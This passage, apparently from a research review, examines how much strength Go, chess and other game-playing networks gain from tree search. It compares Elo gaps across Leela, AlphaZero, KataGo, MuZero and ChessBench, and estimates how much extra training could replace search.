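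The download page uses the headings "filters" and "blocks" for all its main networks, including BT4, which the project calls its strongest transformer. The "24h" in T82's full name, T82-768x15x24h, is the number of heads.

T82's raw rating of 2,292 is also consistent with the gap between two similar networks. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* reports that the raw policy of BT3, a transformer with the same width, depth and number of heads as T82, is 179 Elo points stronger than that of T78, the project's best convolutional network. The convolutional network in the Chessformer tournament matches T78 in size and in the computation it needs, and its rating of 2,096 is 196 points below T82's. The two ratings come from different tournaments, but both tournaments anchor their scales to the same player.

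The 566-point gap therefore belongs to a transformer, and neither tournament measured the search gap of a modern convolutional chess network.

### Stronger chess networks seem to gain less from search

In Go, better KataGo networks gained about as much from extra search as weaker ones, but in chess the stronger network appears to have gained less. Leela leads AlphaZero by 515 points in raw policy play but by 388 when both use 400 simulations.

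Monroe and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they ran their two networks in the same engine, Leela, with the same thinking time. The networks played 2,000 games at each of three time limits, chosen so that the convolutional version would run roughly 160,000, 320,000 or 640,000 playouts per game.

| Playouts per game | Chessformer's lead | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
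| 160,000 | 112 ± 7 | 846 | 223 | 931 |
| 320,000 | 111 ± 7 | 806 | 186 | 1,008 |
| 640,000 | 105 ± 7 | 779 | 190 | 1,031 |

In raw policy play, the same Chessformer leads by 278 points, and the Leela project estimates a lead of 270 for BT4 over T78, which appear to be the same two networks. With search, the lead shrinks by well over half.

Search may be correcting many of the mistakes that make the convolutional network weaker. The number of draws is another possible explanation. At the longest time limit, 52 percent of the games were drawn. Even if the Chessformer had won all the rest, it would have scored 74 percent, equivalent to a lead of only 184 points. With that many draws, it could not have reached a lead of 278 points, however much better its moves were.

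The draw rate would have been even higher from ordinary openings. These games started from unbalanced positions, where one side already has an advantage. Engine testers use such positions to get more decisive results.

It is therefore unclear whether better chess networks depend less on search or whether the rating scale leaves less room for gains at the top. The small decline from 112 to 105 points at longer time limits does not settle this, because the error ranges overlap.

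### Why these gaps cannot be set against Go's

The most obvious difference is the search budget. AlphaGo Zero searched for five seconds per move, enough for perhaps 20,000 simulations, while AlphaZero and Leela ran 400. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) shows how much the budget matters. Its network is rated 1,658 when it plays from the raw policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take a little under five seconds on a consumer graphics card.

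| Program | Game | Search per move | Search gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (T82) | Chess | 400 simulations | 566 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 400 simulations | 693 |
| Network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | Chess | 100,000 searches | 1,593 |
| KataGo | Go | 512 playouts | 1,762 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 5 seconds | 2,130 |

About five seconds of search can give a chess network a gain three quarters the size of AlphaGo Zero's. But the search budget does not fully explain the difference between Go and chess. KataGo gained 1,762 points from 512 playouts in Go, two and a half times what AlphaZero gained from 400 simulations in chess.

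Draws could account for some of the rest, because they compress the chess scale. Go has almost no draws under the usual rules, because the second player's compensation includes half a point, so a slightly better player's advantage turns into wins.

The ratings also depend on who else is playing. Ruoss and colleagues published two versions of their tournament, and the first, in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, had no Leela entries and only one version of Stockfish. AlphaZero's results changed considerably between the two:

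| AlphaZero | First version, 7 players | Final version, 11 players |
|---|---|---|
| Raw policy play | 1,620 | 1,777 |
| One-move value play | 1,853 | 1,992 |
| 400 simulations | 2,502 | 2,470 |
| Search gap | 882 | 693 |

The gap shrank by 189 points, although AlphaZero's network and number of simulations stayed the same. The statistical error in the first version was 15 to 22 points per rating, too little to explain the change. The opponents and the openings both changed between versions, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. In the first version, the players varied their games by choosing the first five moves partly at random, while the final version used set openings.

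Almost all of the change came from full search's advantage over one-move value play, which fell from 649 to 478 points. The gain from one-move value play fell only from 233 to 215. The search gap could therefore realistically be off by 100 or 200 points, even in a tournament with thousands of games and narrow error ranges. An error that size could exceed the 127-point difference between AlphaZero's gap and Leela's, though those two gaps at least come from the same tournament.

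### Ratings against humans and the label "grandmaster"

The absolute ratings are even less certain than the differences between them, because the scale is anchored to the network rated 2,299 against bots (228 games) but 2,895 against humans (174 games).

If the team had used the human rating instead, every player in the tournament would have been rated 596 points higher. AlphaZero's raw policy would have been rated 2,373 and Leela's 2,888, with the search gaps unchanged. This uncertainty makes comparisons between raw policy play and human masters unreliable, but it doesn't affect estimates of how much search adds.

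Jenner and colleagues also cite a Lichess bot that used only a Leela policy network, slightly smaller than T82, and reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2,600. They judge the bot clearly weaker than the best human players but far stronger than most amateurs. T82's raw policy was rated 2,292 in the tournament.

Ruoss and colleagues call their largest network grandmaster-level because of its 2,895 rating, though they limit the claim to games against humans. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also calls a Leela network grandmaster-level.

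*Beyond Search-Imitation* rejects the label "grandmaster" and uses "master" instead. Its main objection is that the evidence from games against humans comes almost entirely from online blitz, where ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of the same strength. The only other reported games are a five-game exhibition against an opponent rated 2100. None of these networks has played at classical time controls, which give each player hours to think, and the paper argues that only such games could settle a claim to grandmaster strength.

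The objection is sound, and the 2,895 rating has a further weakness. The network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning, because it rated many moves as equally good and switched between plans. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule. If the network gave all of its top five moves more than a 99 percent chance of winning, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The rule applied only when the game was nearly decided, but a conventional search engine still chose some of the moves of a player described as working without search.

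## How strength grows with search, and what training can replace

Developers can strengthen a Go or chess program by letting it search more for each move or by training its network for longer. The gaps reported so far show how much strength a program loses without search, but not how much extra training would recover it. The most direct measurement of this trade-off comes from Hex, a simpler board game, where ten times more training replaced about fifteen times more search. At that rate, about 200 times the original training would replace a 512-node search.

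### The Hex experiments

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws to compress the ratings. Computers can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so perfect play sets the maximum rating on those boards.

In 2021, Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The models differed in network size and training compute, the total arithmetic used to train them, but all trained with 64-node searches. To see how training and search trade off, Jones then had models play with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. A one-node tree contains only the current position, so the model plays from its raw policy.

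On every board, strength stayed near random play until training compute passed some minimum. It then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute until it levelled off at perfect play. In that range, a model trained with twice its opponent's compute leads by about 150 points and should score 70 percent. Each step up in board width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. These patterns were regular enough for Jones to predict results on larger boards from experiments on smaller ones, which took less compute.

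Search and training also traded off at a steady rate. A model with 10 times the training compute reached the same strength with about a fifteenth of the play-time search, and this continued down to a single node. The two results combine into a rough formula for the rising part of the curve:

Elo ≈ constant + 500 · log₁₀(training compute) + 425 · log₁₀(nodes)

The figure of 425 is 500 divided by log₁₀ 15. It equals 128 points per doubling of search, which is within the range of the KataGo estimates.

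The formula adds the two terms, so a tenfold larger search is worth 425 points to both a weak network and a strong one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the same pattern in AlphaZero's board-game results, where more search improved play at every training checkpoint. Extra training can therefore bring a network's raw play up to the level its predecessor reached with search, but the new network will gain just as much from searching. The gap between play with and without search closes only near perfect play, where neither training nor search can add more strength.

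### What it would take to remove a 512-node search

Each tenfold increase in training cuts the search needed by a factor of 15. Going from 512 nodes to one therefore takes log 512 / log 15, or about 2.3, such increases, which is about 200 times as much training (10^2.3). By the formula, the search was worth about 1,150 Elo points.

The time and money that would take depend on the original training run. AlphaGo Zero's larger network trained for 40 days, so 200 times as much training would take 22 years on the same hardware. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* trained for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43 to rent. Two hundred times as much would take 500 days and cost under $9,000.

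Both calculations assume that Go and chess behave like Hex on a small board, so neither is a forecast. A network can get close to perfect play in 9×9 Hex, so we would expect enough training to make search unnecessary there. Nobody knows how far today's Go and chess networks are from perfect play, or whether any practical network could reach the required accuracy in one evaluation. The straight-line trend might stop holding long before search is reduced to a single node.

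KataGo's ratings fit the Hex numbers poorly. Its 512-playout search was worth an estimated 1,762 points, about 50% more than the formula gives. If training in Go also added 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, making up for the loss of search would take about 3,300 times the training compute instead of 200. But the gain from training may also be quite different in Go, so the estimate of 3,300 is no more reliable than the estimate of 200.

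According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, using ten times more computation at the time of use often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more training. That range draws on Jones and on a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson that covers several techniques besides tree search. At those rates, a 512-node search would match about 23 to 512 times the training.

The review's entry for MCTS, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, also gives a limit on how much search training can replace. At most, about 40 times more training replaces 40 times more search, and this range shrinks suddenly to nothing as the model approaches perfect play. On those figures, training could cut a 512-node search to about 13 nodes, but cutting it further would be inefficient or impossible.

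Jones's slope also depends on the network, because it follows the best models at each level of compute, and a larger budget calls for a larger network. Training the same network for longer eventually stops helping. Near the end of the chess run, 28 successive strength tests over 9.2 hours averaged 3 points higher in the second half than in the first. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* predicts that more training of that kind would add tens of points at most. A larger network that continued training from the same weights matched the old one but did not clearly pass it.

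### One position against all of them

Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve the network's choices in every position that might arise. Most of what the network learns in training is irrelevant to any particular move, but it remains available for all later ones.

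Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*. They consider a player who can improve a policy only in a limited set of positions and must keep the old policy everywhere else. The best possible improvement is the solution of a smaller decision problem confined to that set. If play cannot return to the set after leaving it, the smaller problem can end at the boundary, with the old policy's expected result from there as the payoff. A tree search has much the same form, with the positions in the tree as the limited set and the value head estimating the payoffs at the edge. The theory covers a single decision-maker, so applying it to a two-player game means treating the opponent's behavior as part of the environment.

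Training does not cover all positions equally well. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) ranked Connect Four positions by how often they occurred in AlphaZero's games and compared the value head's estimates with the exact results. The errors grew as positions became rarer, even though rare positions tend to come late in the game, when a conventional solver needs exponentially less time to work them out.

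If the same holds in larger games, training and search complement each other well. Training prepares the network for common positions, and search can deal with unfamiliar ones as they arise. Replacing search entirely would mean training on an enormous number of positions that each turn up very rarely, which may be why the last part of search's contribution takes so much training to replace.

A program can also give more search to the positions that benefit most from it. In the chess project, extra search helped little in positions that were already decided or where the search spread its visits very widely. It helped most in contested positions with a few serious candidate moves. But a learned controller that divided the budget this way matched deep-search results only as closely as uniform search did with an 18 percent larger budget.

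### How many moves make training worthwhile

Training uses compute once, while search uses it on every move. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that where to add compute therefore depends on how often people will use the system. We can use the Hex exchange rate between training and search to calculate how much use makes extra training the better choice.

Let T be the compute that trained the original network, e the cost of one evaluation, and M the number of moves the program will play in its lifetime. With a 512-node search, the total cost is T + 512·M·e. With 201 times the training and no search, it is 201·T + M·e. The two are equal when

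M ≈ 0.39 · T / e

So dropping search saves compute overall once the number of moves the program plays exceeds about 0.39 times the number of evaluations possible with the compute used for its original training. A larger network needs more compute per evaluation, but even a 14-fold increase only raises the 0.39 to 0.40.

Those are the two extremes, and a mixture is usually much cheaper. Multiplying training by 10^x divides search by 15^x, and the total cost is lowest when

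compute spent on play / compute spent on training = ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85

This is an example of the rule Epoch AI derives for any constant exchange rate between training compute and compute for use. The plan that uses the least total compute spends 54 percent of it on training and 46 percent on play.

The chess run gives a realistic size for T. It used an estimated 100 billion simulations, so T/e is roughly 100 billion, not counting the compute used to update the network. The table applies the Hex exchange rate to a run of that size and lists options that would play equally well, with each total given as a multiple of the original training compute.

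| Moves to be played | Original network, 512 nodes | 201 times the training, no search | Cheapest plan | Cost of cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.5 | 201 | 0.8 times the training, 673 nodes | 1.5 |
| 10 billion | 52 | 201 | 6.6 times the training, 56 nodes | 12 |
| 1 trillion | 5,121 | 211 | 55 times the training, 5 nodes | 101 |
| 100 trillion | 512,001 | 1,201 | 201 times the training, no search | 1,201 |

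The two extremes break even at 39 billion moves, or 750 million games at about 52 moves per player, the average in the chess run's training games. But the plan that uses the least compute still includes some search until the program has about 17 trillion moves to play. A tournament program, which might play a few thousand games, should clearly search. Only a service playing on a vast scale would save compute by removing search completely, and only if training could keep replacing search at the same rate down to one node.

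The calculation counts only arithmetic, and real hardware can make the exchange less favorable. In one of the chess project's tests, a network 13 times smaller than its teacher should have been able to run 850 searches with the arithmetic the larger network needed for 64. It managed only 186 in the time the larger network took, because the program also has to maintain the tree and prepare positions for the graphics card. The formula also leaves out limits on thinking time, and a player who must answer instantly cannot gain strength from search.

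### Scaling in other games

Later work confirms that AlphaZero's strength can grow steadily with resources, but that it sometimes stops doing so. Neumann and Gros express strength as a number γ, such that a player with strength γ₁ has an expected score of γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂) against one with strength γ₂. An Elo rating is 400 · log₁₀ γ plus a constant. In Connect Four and Pentago, γ grew as a power of network size and as a power of training compute. Elo therefore grew linearly with the logarithm of each, the same relationship that Jones found. Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase corresponds to γ growing as compute to the power 1.25.

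In checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The peak was not perfect play, since Oware networks trained with different settings became stronger. Neumann and Gros trace the decline to the structure of the games. Many openings in checkers and Oware lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks learned these endings better but were worse at judging early positions, which matter more.

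All the agents in these experiments used 300 simulations per move in both training and play, so the results don't measure the trade-off between search and training. They do show that extra training resources can make a program weaker, in which case the extra training can't replace any search.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* keeps the network fixed and varies the search. Each rating comes from 100 games against whichever setting of the Stockfish engine produced the closest match.

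| Searches per move | Rating | Gain since the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Up to 1,000 searches, the gain per doubling is close to the 128 points implied by the Hex results. After that, it drops by more than half. The individual ratings are uncertain by about 50 points, and at 100 searches the results against the two Stockfish settings differed by 128 points, but the slowdown appears against both. The deepest searches also explored 4 or 16 branches at once to save time, so each branch was chosen with less information. At 1,000 searches, exploring 16 branches at once lowered the rating by only about 45 points, so this is unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown. Draws probably contribute more. In the hardest match at 100,000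 searches, 56 of the 100 games were drawn.

Because search has diminishing returns, a very deep search may take much less extra training to shorten than to eliminate. If training in chess also added 500 points per tenfold increase, less than twice the training would make up for cutting the search from 100,000 to 10,000, but replacing the first 100 searches would take about 40 times the training.

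The same project compared its network with a smaller one distilled from its training data, with one-thirteenth as many parameters. The small network was rated 2,873 with 100,000 searches, slightly below the large network's 2,925 with 1,000, so it would need more than 100 times as much search to match it. In the test mentioned above, a similar small network needed 850 searches to match its teacher's strength with 64, about 13 times as many. The networks and teachers were not identical, but the results suggest that a poor network becomes harder to compensate for with search as the target strength rises, whereas under Jones's constant rate the difficulty would stay the same.

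Poker programs also became much stronger with planning during play. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), Noam Brown recalls that the program Claudico lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. He later built the first program to beat top players at no-limit Texas hold 'em, and the slides present planning as an important part of that progress. In an interview with Imbue, *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he says that the methods used in poker and Go were each fairly specific to their game. The two poker matches do not isolate the effect of search, and they give no exchange rate between training and search to compare with the one for Hex.

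### Whether the policy head catches up with its own search

A policy head learns to imitate the search, so one might expect the two to converge as training goes on. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* tested this with early and final versions of two KataGo networks, one with 20 blocks and one with 40. One measure was the hit rate, the share of positions where the policy head's top move matches the search's. The test positions came from four complete games, including one from 1846 and AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol.

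Over all 956 positions, the hit rate rose from 57.5 percent for the early 20-block network to 58.9 percent for the final one, and from 58.7 to 61.5 percent for the 40-block network. These gains are small, and in the one amateur game longer training lowered the hit rate at both network sizes. Even the strongest network's move differed from the one its own search chose in almost two of every five positions.

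For the Kullback–Leibler comparison described earlier, the researchers took one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs, because positions from the same game resemble each other. On average across these positions, the stronger of the two networks had a policy closer to the result of its own search.

That finding seems to conflict with the parallel Elo curves, where stronger KataGo networks gain as much from extra search as weaker ones. If the policy already agrees better with the search, the search should add less.

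The conflict disappears if search removes a similar proportion of each network's mistakes. Suppose a weak network makes a game-losing mistake on 4 percent of its moves without search and 1 percent with it, while a strong network makes one on 0.4 percent and 0.1 percent. Search changes the strong network's decision far less often, but it cuts both networks' serious mistakes by three quarters. Elo reflects the ratio between two players' chances, so a similar reduction in mistakes can produce a similar gain in rating. Husna and Müller's results on endgame puzzles fit this account, with a small search removing an even larger share of the strong network's errors.

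Divergence is also a poor measure of lost strength. Go positions often contain several equally good moves, and a policy head loses no strength by preferring one while the search prefers another. In other positions, a small shift in probability changes the chosen move and loses the game. Because the test compares each network with its own search, it cannot detect mistakes that the two share.

Searches with different budgets also disagree with each other. In the chess project, a 600-visit search chose the same move as a 10,000-visit search by the same network in only 72.4 percent of positions. In Go, after the first few simulations, the search's divergence from the policy head kept growing as the search ran longer. The policy head's target therefore depends on the search budget. KataGo's policy can come closer to what a search of a given size would choose while a larger search still finds improvements,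 which is consistent with both the smaller average divergence and the parallel curves.

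## Experiments that move search from play into training

KataGo's policy head learns to imitate its search but does not quite match it. The effect of playing without search varies by task. When researchers trained MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, with search and then switched search off in final play, it kept a median of 90 percent of its score across eight tasks, but only 56 percent in Go on a 9×9 board.

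In chess, researchers have also trained networks to play without search. The best network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations is 412 Elo points weaker than the Stockfish setting that produced those evaluations. Self-play without search has added fewer than 20 Elo points to one of Leela's strongest networks. Training can replace much of the search, but in Go and chess, programs that search have remained stronger.

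### Switching search off stage by stage

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which uses a learned model instead. One part of MuZero's network turns the current observation into a hidden state, an array of numbers. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored. The policy and value heads work from these hidden states, so MCTS can build its tree without generating real positions. This lets MuZero learn video games as well as board games.

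MuZero uses search to produce the policy head's training target (the visit shares, as in AlphaZero), to pick moves in the games that supply the training data, and to pick moves when the finished program plays. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses on and off separately in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of the full program, which uses search in all three ways. None of the versions shown searches in final play.

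| Task | Search for targets only | Search in training games only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up and balance a double pendulum) | -0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (make a simulated animal run) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (make a simulated body stand) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a simplified version with changing mazes) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
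| Sokoban (push boxes onto marked squares) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go, 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

The full program ran 10 to 150 simulations per move, depending on the task. Where a full search did not set the targets, the program computed them by looking one step ahead. A version whose only search was this one-step lookahead had a median score of 46.7.

Search during training raised the median from 46.7 to 90.3, and search in final play added the last 9.7 points. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search in final play gives only a small boost in most of these tasks but can be crucial, as in Acrobot and Go.

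The apparent size of the boost depends on how it is measured. In Sokoban, the full program solved 97 percent of the puzzles, against 85 percent without search in final play. Search therefore raised the success rate by 12 percentage points and eliminated four fifths of the failures.

In Go, each version played against Pachi, set to strong amateur level. MuZero won 72 percent of its games with search and 40 percent without it. Those win rates imply a difference of about 235 Elo points. This is a small gain for 150 simulations, which would add more than 900 points at the rate found in Hex. But results against one opponent can be misleading, as AlphaGo's games against Pachi showed.

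Even 235 points may overstate the contribution of search. Without search, the program drew each move at random according to the policy head's probabilities, which sometimes produced a bad move, instead of playing the most probable move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* shows how much this can weaken play in chess. One of Leela's networks, playing without search, gained 361 points when the program sharpened the probabilities before drawing from them. The version of MuZero that searched also drew its moves at random, but according to each move's share of the search's visits.

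### Why search adds less in video games

Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found a similar contrast between Go and video games. They trained MuZero to play Go with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. After training, its play kept improving as they extended the search to 10 seconds per move. Across 57 Atari games, extra search raised the average score only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played well using the raw policy alone. The researchers suggest that by the end of training the raw policy had internalized the benefits of search.

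Throughout training, search beat the raw policy by a consistent margin in Ms. Pac-Man. In Go, longer searches had a much larger advantage, which also persisted. So even in Ms. Pac-Man, the policy head improved without matching the strength of its own search.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also suggest that the plateau in Atari may occur because MuZero's learned model is too inaccurate there for longer searches to help. This was not a problem in Go, where MuZero searched as effectively with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the real rules.

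Hamrick and colleagues tested this explanation in all their tasks except Go by letting the search use the real simulator. Searches of 25, 125 and 625 simulations improved on the normal program by a median of only about 2 percentage points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception. Its score more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator also revealed information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again. An inaccurate model was therefore not the main obstacle in most of the tasks. Either the policy head had little left to learn from search, or errors in the value head were limiting the search.

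*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied three tasks in which search made more difference: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Atari's Breakout. Throughout training, the program played substantially better with search than with the policy head alone, although here too it drew the policy head's moves at random. He and colleagues also found that the learned model becomes less accurate as play departs from the policy that generated its training data. Searching with this model can therefore refine the current way of playing but is a poor guide to very different ones. The policy head helps by steering the search toward moves whose results the model predicts better.

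Hamrick and colleagues tested search without guidance from the policy head by replacing MCTS with a breadth-first search that tries every action and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when it used the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five evaluations amount to one-move value play, which did much worse than the policy head. In chess, though, one-move value play beats raw policy play for both AlphaZero and Leela. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that the value head makes larger errors on actions the policy rarely takes.

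### How much search the training needs

Networks often learn well with only a little search during training. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the training search to two steps ahead, the networks still learned to play reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, though deeper trees helped in both. Larger training budgets produced stronger policy heads up to a point, but beyond it performance fell in many tasks. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained an effective policy with just 6 simulations per move, too few to try each of the game's 8 possible actions. Networks that trained with more simulations improved faster.

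Removing search from training altogether reduced performance much more. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow and from its own later estimates. It learned more slowly than MuZero and levelled off at a much lower score. The Q-learning version also played without search, so the comparison combines the effects of removing search from training and from play. But in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, MuZero kept 92.5 percent of its Ms. Pac-Man score when search was removed only from play, so most of the difference probably comes from training.

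MuZero Reanalyze also uses search to learn more from past games. It searches stored positions again with the latest network and uses the new results as targets in 80 percent of its policy updates. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, its median score was 731 percent of the human level, compared with 431 percent for the best earlier method without a learned model, given the same amount of experience. Hamrick and colleagues speculate that when the final task is the same as the training task, extra computation may help more if it is used to search stored positions again than to search longer during play.

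In Minipacman, search during play gave only limited help on mazes that the network had not seen in training. Hamrick and colleagues trained networks on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations, and scores dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the real simulator gave larger gains, but scores levelled off well below those of a network trained directly on the new mazes. Search can make up for gaps in training only if the policy and value heads still work reasonably well in the unfamiliar situation.

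### Learning chess from Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues used search only to label their training data. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish searched each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The team then converted its scores, which are in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), into win percentages:

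win percentage = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 · centipawns))

For example, an advantage of one pawn becomes 59 percent. This produced 15.3 billion labels for individual moves, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute.

The team trained networks to predict three different targets, each of which gives a way to choose moves:

| Target | What the network predicts | Labels | How the program chooses | Evaluations per move |
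|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | Win percentage after a given move | 15.3 billion | Plays the legal move with the highest value | About 30 |
| State value | Win percentage in a given position | 530 million | Plays the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent | About 30 |
| Best move | Stockfish's preferred move | 528 million | Plays the most probable move | 1 |

The main networks predict action values. They divide the scale from 0 to 100 percent into 128 bins and give each bin a probability. Averaging over the bins gives an estimated value Q(s, a) for move a in position s, and the program plays

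chosen move = argmax over legal moves a of Q(s, a)

The program builds no search tree and never examines the opponent's replies, but it still picks the move with the highest learned evaluation, so the edge instantiation argument applies. A program using a network trained on best moves also picks the move with the highest output, but that output estimates how likely Stockfish is to choose the move, not how well the move will turn out.

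The largest network has 270 million parameters and a tournament rating of 2,299. Its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, has a rating of 2,711. At these ratings, the network should score about 8.5 percent against its teacher. When Stockfish had the same total time, 1.5 seconds per position, but could divide it freely among the moves, its rating was 2,935.

Larger networks came closer to the teacher, but with diminishing returns. Networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters are rated 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299. The last doubling in size added 40 points, with an uncertainty of about 22. If each further doubling also added 40 points, matching the teacher would take more than 300 billion parameters. That extrapolation is very rough, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale alone would close the gap.

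Giving the teacher more time did not help, at least for small networks. When the team raised Stockfish's time per label from 50 to 500 milliseconds, the puzzle accuracy of networks with 9 million parameters trained on those labels went from 84.0 to 83.3 percent. At this size, the limit was the network's capacity to learn rather than the depth of Stockfish's search.

The mix of training positions mattered far more. ChessBench includes each position once, no matter how many games it appeared in. When the team instead trained on positions in proportion to how often they occurred, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. This fits the idea that replacing search requires training on very many rare positions.

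The choice of target also made a large difference. In a test with 40 million labels for each target, networks trained on action values and state values rated 252 and 264 points above one trained on best moves. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the information in the labels. The best-move label gives Stockfish's first choice, but not how much better it is than the other moves or how those moves compare with each other. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap.

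But a network trained on values evaluates every legal move before choosing, while one trained on best moves runs only once per move. For AlphaZero and Leela, evaluating every move added more than 100 points by itself. Part of the 250-point advantage may therefore come from the extra evaluations during play.

ChessBench is a cleaner test of whether training can absorb a search than AlphaZero's own training, because its Stockfish labels are fixed and a network could in principle match them exactly. AlphaZero's training target changes as the network improves, since a better network also makes the search better. The 412-point gap measures how far this network, trained on this data, fell short of one particular search. A network that closed the gap might still become stronger with a search of its own, which the tournament did not test.

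### Training Leela's network to play without search

Leela's released network learned from games played with search. *Beyond Search-Imitation*, published in August 2026, argues that this prepares the network poorly for playing without search, partly because the training target is wrong. That target is the search's visit shares, which are only a rough guide to which move gives a player without search the best chance of winning. For example, a sacrifice might win only if the player finds several exact moves afterward. A program can rely on search to find them, but its raw policy might do better with a quieter move.

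The training positions are also a poor match for play without search, because they come from games in which both sides searched. A weaker player without search makes different mistakes and ends up in different positions. Self-play without search addresses both problems, because the network learns from its own games and from how well its own moves work out.

Starting from a copy of BT4, Leela's Chessformer network, the program played 1,024 games in parallel without search. After one move in each game, it updated the network, and it repeated this 2,000 times, for a total of about two million moves. For each move, it calculated

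A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v is the value head's estimate of the expected score, from 0 to 1, for the player to move. The position before the move is s and the position after it is s′. Because the opponent is to move in s′, the program subtracts v(s′) from 1. If A is positive, the move turned out better than the value head's estimate, and training makes the move more likely.

This process alone tends to concentrate all the probability on one move. Without a safeguard, the trained network played the same four-move opening, counting both sides' moves, 99.9 percent of the time. The main version therefore adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy to the new one, which becomes large if the new policy gives almost no probability to a move that the original policy rated highly. Some versions also reduce the randomness of self-play when the value head predicts the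 result with high confidence.

| Training after Leela's release | Randomness in self-play | Puzzles solved | Change in rating without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.85% | |
| Self-play with the penalty | Adaptive | 94.87% | +11.7 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with the penalty | Fixed | 94.72% | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play with a bonus for spreading probability over all moves | Adaptive | 94.90% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
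| Self-play without penalty or bonus | Adaptive | 94.06% | +9.8 ± 8.2 |
| Supervised training on puzzle solutions | | 96.80% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

The improvement on puzzles is clear, but the gain in playing strength is small. The highest-rated version scored 52 percent in 1,000 games against the original network, and because it was the best of many versions, some of its 16.6-point gain is probably luck. By comparison, a search with 400 simulations added 566 points to Leela's T82 network. That is a different network, and 2,000 updates is a short training run, but this experiment gives little sign that raw play was so far behind because networks were trained to imitate search.

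The puzzle-trained network in the last row lost playing strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* attributes this loss to training on a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from the network's own play.

The kinds of mistakes that self-play corrected also reveal a difference between this training and search. The main version with adaptive randomness corrected 1,595 of the original network's 6,840 wrong moves on puzzles. Its success depended on how much probability the original policy had given the right move:

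| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | None |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

Self-play without search can reinforce a move only after playing it, and it rarely plays moves that the policy head gives a very low probability. A large enough tree search eventually visits such moves and can find good ones, which self-play without search never did in this experiment.

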